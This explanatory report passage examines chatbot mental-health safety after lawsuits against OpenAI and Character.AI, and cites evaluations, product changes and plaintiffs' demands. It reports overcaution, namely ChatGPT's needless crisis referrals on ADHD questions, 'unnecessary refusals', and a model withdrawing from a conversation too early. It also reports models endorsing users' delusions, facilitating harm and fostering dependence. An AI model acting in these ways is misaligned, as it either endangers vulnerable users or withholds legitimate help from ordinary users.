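Independent researchers have also found large improvements since GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) had various models reply to 589 excerpts from real conversations of 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them. A separate model judged each reply. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3% of cases, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The share of replies that facilitated harm fell from 6.7% to under 1%.

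Long conversations remained a problem. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The tests didn't include ChatGPT's alerts and other surrounding safeguards, so they don't measure how the whole product performs.

GPT-4o's predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, showed delusional behaviour in only 32.3% of cases. This could help the families suing over GPT-4o, because it suggests that OpenAI already had a model with less of this fault. But a jury might not consider GPT-4 Turbo safer overall, because it discouraged harm in only 13.2% of the relevant cases, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

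*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (October 2026) tested public chatbots with simulated users in different stages of a crisis. It reports rates of high-intensity harm of 10% to 23% for GPT-5.5 and 8% to 12% for Claude. In the cases it describes, both models asked a teenage girl about suicidal intent in their first reply. It also warns that a warm reply can deepen a user's dependence, so a sympathetic tone is a poor measure of safety.

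Common Sense Media tested the teenage version most directly, by sending ChatGPT the same prompts before and after the August 2026 launch. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. The share encouraging the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Nearly every reply to these prompts contained a question before the launch, often to check on the user's safety, but only 13% did afterwards.

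The group rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, even though ChatGPT generally refused to provide methods of self-harm. ChatGPT made fewer referrals to hotlines when OpenAI launched the teenage settings, which it presented as adding protection. The group acknowledged that the settings may not have caused the decline, because OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

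### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

Character.AI's October 2025 announcement of its age limit cited news reports and questions from regulators, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Futurism's *Scratch That* pointed out that it never mentioned the lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reported that Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said he had never seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation. Neither account is neutral, because a company defending a lawsuit doesn't want its safety measures to look like an admission, and the families' lawyer has reason to see the age limit as a result of his work.

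OpenAI came closer to acknowledging a connection. On the day the Raines sued, it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to publish its plans earlier than it intended. But it also reported that GPT-5, released before the suit, already gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A week later, OpenAI said this work had already been under way, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

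The retirement of GPT-4o is even harder to attribute to the suits. OpenAI (2026) gave low use as one reason, as only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It kept the model available to software developers. OpenAI had first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early August 2025, before any of the ChatGPT families sued, but restored it for paying customers after they protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

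Other pressures were strong at the same time:

- **Press coverage.** In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Within weeks Meta said it was training them to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers, although it wasn't a defendant in the Character.AI or ChatGPT suits.
- **Regulators.** The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven chatbot companies in September 2025, including OpenAI and Character Technologies. OpenAI says it consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about parental controls. Both were then reviewing its plan to restructure the company.
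- **New laws.** California enacted its companion chatbot law in October 2025. Two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors on 28 October, the day before Character.AI announced its own ban.
- **Users.** Their complaints sometimes pushed the other way, as when OpenAI restored GPT-4o.
- **The companies' own research.** OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance and sycophancy before the Raines sued.

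These explanations overlap, because reporters and regulators also got detailed allegations and chat logs from the lawsuits. Even if Character.AI acted because of news reports about Sewell Setzer, his mother's suit may have been an indirect cause.

Internal product plans would be the best evidence of whether a lawsuit prompted a change. If OpenAI had scheduled parental alerts before it knew about the Raines' suit, the suit could at most have brought them forward. Announcing a safety feature the day a suit is filed suggests the feature was already planned, since a company can't usually build and test one in a day. But the threat of a suit may still have influenced those plans, because a company may know for months that one is likely. The families can request dated plans in discovery, though they normally can't see what OpenAI's lawyers advised. No such plans are known to be public.

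Researchers could also run one test on successive models from companies that families sued at different times, and check whether each company's models improved faster after its first suit. Claude's results already show that Anthropic, which is not a defendant in the Character.AI and ChatGPT suits, can do at least as well as OpenAI on a crisis test. Liability may still matter, since Anthropic may want to avoid a first suit as much as OpenAI wants to avoid another.

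On the evidence so far, the suits probably affected when companies announced changes and which features they built for teenagers more than how they trained their models. The Raines asked for parental controls in their suit, and OpenAI promised them the same day and launched them five weeks later. But OpenAI had begun its work on sycophancy months before the suit.

### Unwanted effects

More caution has made ChatGPT less useful to some people. OpenAI acknowledged when it retired GPT-4o that users had complained about "unnecessary refusals" and "preachy responses". Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for one. Teenagers who see so many needless referrals may ignore one they need.

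A referral can also put people off. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, describes a user who avoided the American crisis line 988 because it had checked their location. Mental health professionals in the study accepted that a refusal might feel like abandonment, but thought it was less risky than relying on a chatbot in a crisis. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) notes that current laws, including California's, don't specify what a chatbot should do if a user refuses a referral.

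In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and Drożdż (2026) gave 15 models the same 30 messages over 30 days, imitating a person gradually becoming psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the simulated person's experiences as a medical problem too early and withdrew from the conversation. Lawsuits may not explain that result, but it shows how an overcautious model could behave.

Character.AI's ban affected about 10% of its 20 million users, SiliconANGLE reported. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, told Fortune that the company hadn't addressed the possible psychological effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become dependent. She also objected that the features behind that dependence would remain for adults. The protests over GPT-4o show that some users were strongly attached to it, but no known study has measured whether losing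 either service harmed people.

The new safeguards also require closer monitoring of users. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals the system uses to estimate age, including how long an account has existed, the times of day a person is active and patterns of use. An adult the system mistakes for a child can prove their age with a selfie. Since the May 2026 update, ChatGPT has kept notes about signs of danger for use in later conversations, although OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time.

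This loss of privacy doesn't guarantee protection. Common Sense Media registered accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, writing as younger teenagers. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this.

#### The risk of doing research

Meta's internal research shows why a company might stop looking for harm that plaintiffs could later cite. A plaintiffs' brief unsealed in the federal social media cases in November 2025 describes a 2020 project in which Meta studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and the plaintiffs accuse it of burying the results. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

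In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers' mental health to reduce the company's liability, and ruled that Meta couldn't keep the advice confidential. The ruling is direct evidence that the threat of lawsuits can distort research, and it also shows the risk of trying to hide the results.

OpenAI's record is more encouraging. Two months after the Raines sued, it published estimates of how many of its users were in crisis and promised to test future models for emotional reliance. But outsiders can't know how many studies a company decides not to run.

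Safety features can create legal risks too. In their October 2026 complaints, states accuse OpenAI of using various measures to put up a "façade of safety", in Bernard and Hendrix's words. A company can reduce that risk by making its safeguards work or by describing them more modestly. It could also keep them unannounced, but parents would then know less.

### The design changes plaintiffs want

The Raines' complaint asks for an unusually specific court order. The table compares its main demands with what OpenAI offered by autumn 2026.

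| The Raines' demand | What OpenAI offered |
|---|---|
| Verify users' ages | An estimate of age, with identity checks for adults who dispute it |
| Require parental consent and provide controls | Controls for linked accounts, but no check that a parent has consented |
| Tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerts for linked accounts, after human review |
| End conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm | Refusals and crisis resources, but the conversation can continue |
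| Refuse to discuss such methods in a way users can't get around | Trained refusals and automatic blocking, which OpenAI admits can fail |
| Warn users about psychological dependence | Reminders to take breaks and that ChatGPT is AI |
| Submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor | No equivalent announced |

OpenAI's approach differs most from the Raines' on ending conversations. Its October 2025 post includes a sample reply to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply rejects the belief and suggests a doctor or a crisis line, but adds "Let's keep talking." Sterna and colleagues found a weakness in this approach, because the GPT models they tested recognized the growing delusions but responded as if their own help was enough. An alert to a human could make up for that without ending the conversation, but only if it reaches someone in time.

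So far, OpenAI's alerts to parents don't seem reliable. Common Sense Media's testers posed as teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. They explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but the group said some of its accounts had been linked for at least that long.

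Common Sense Media, which isn't a party to these suits, recommends more detailed changes. It says ChatGPT should ask whether a user is safe and treat it as a warning sign when a user asks it to forget what they said about a crisis. It also says ChatGPT shouldn't interrupt a conversation about a crisis with a product survey, which happened when a tester described hearing voices after four days without sleep. A family could propose any of these changes as a reasonable alternative design, because each is specific and looks inexpensive.

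The audits may be the most valuable item on the Raines' list. Parents can't easily test whether an alert works, and the company that built it has an interest in saying it does. Meta accepted an independent auditor in its settlement with the states. A similar order against OpenAI would also raise fewer free speech problems than an order about how ChatGPT should talk.
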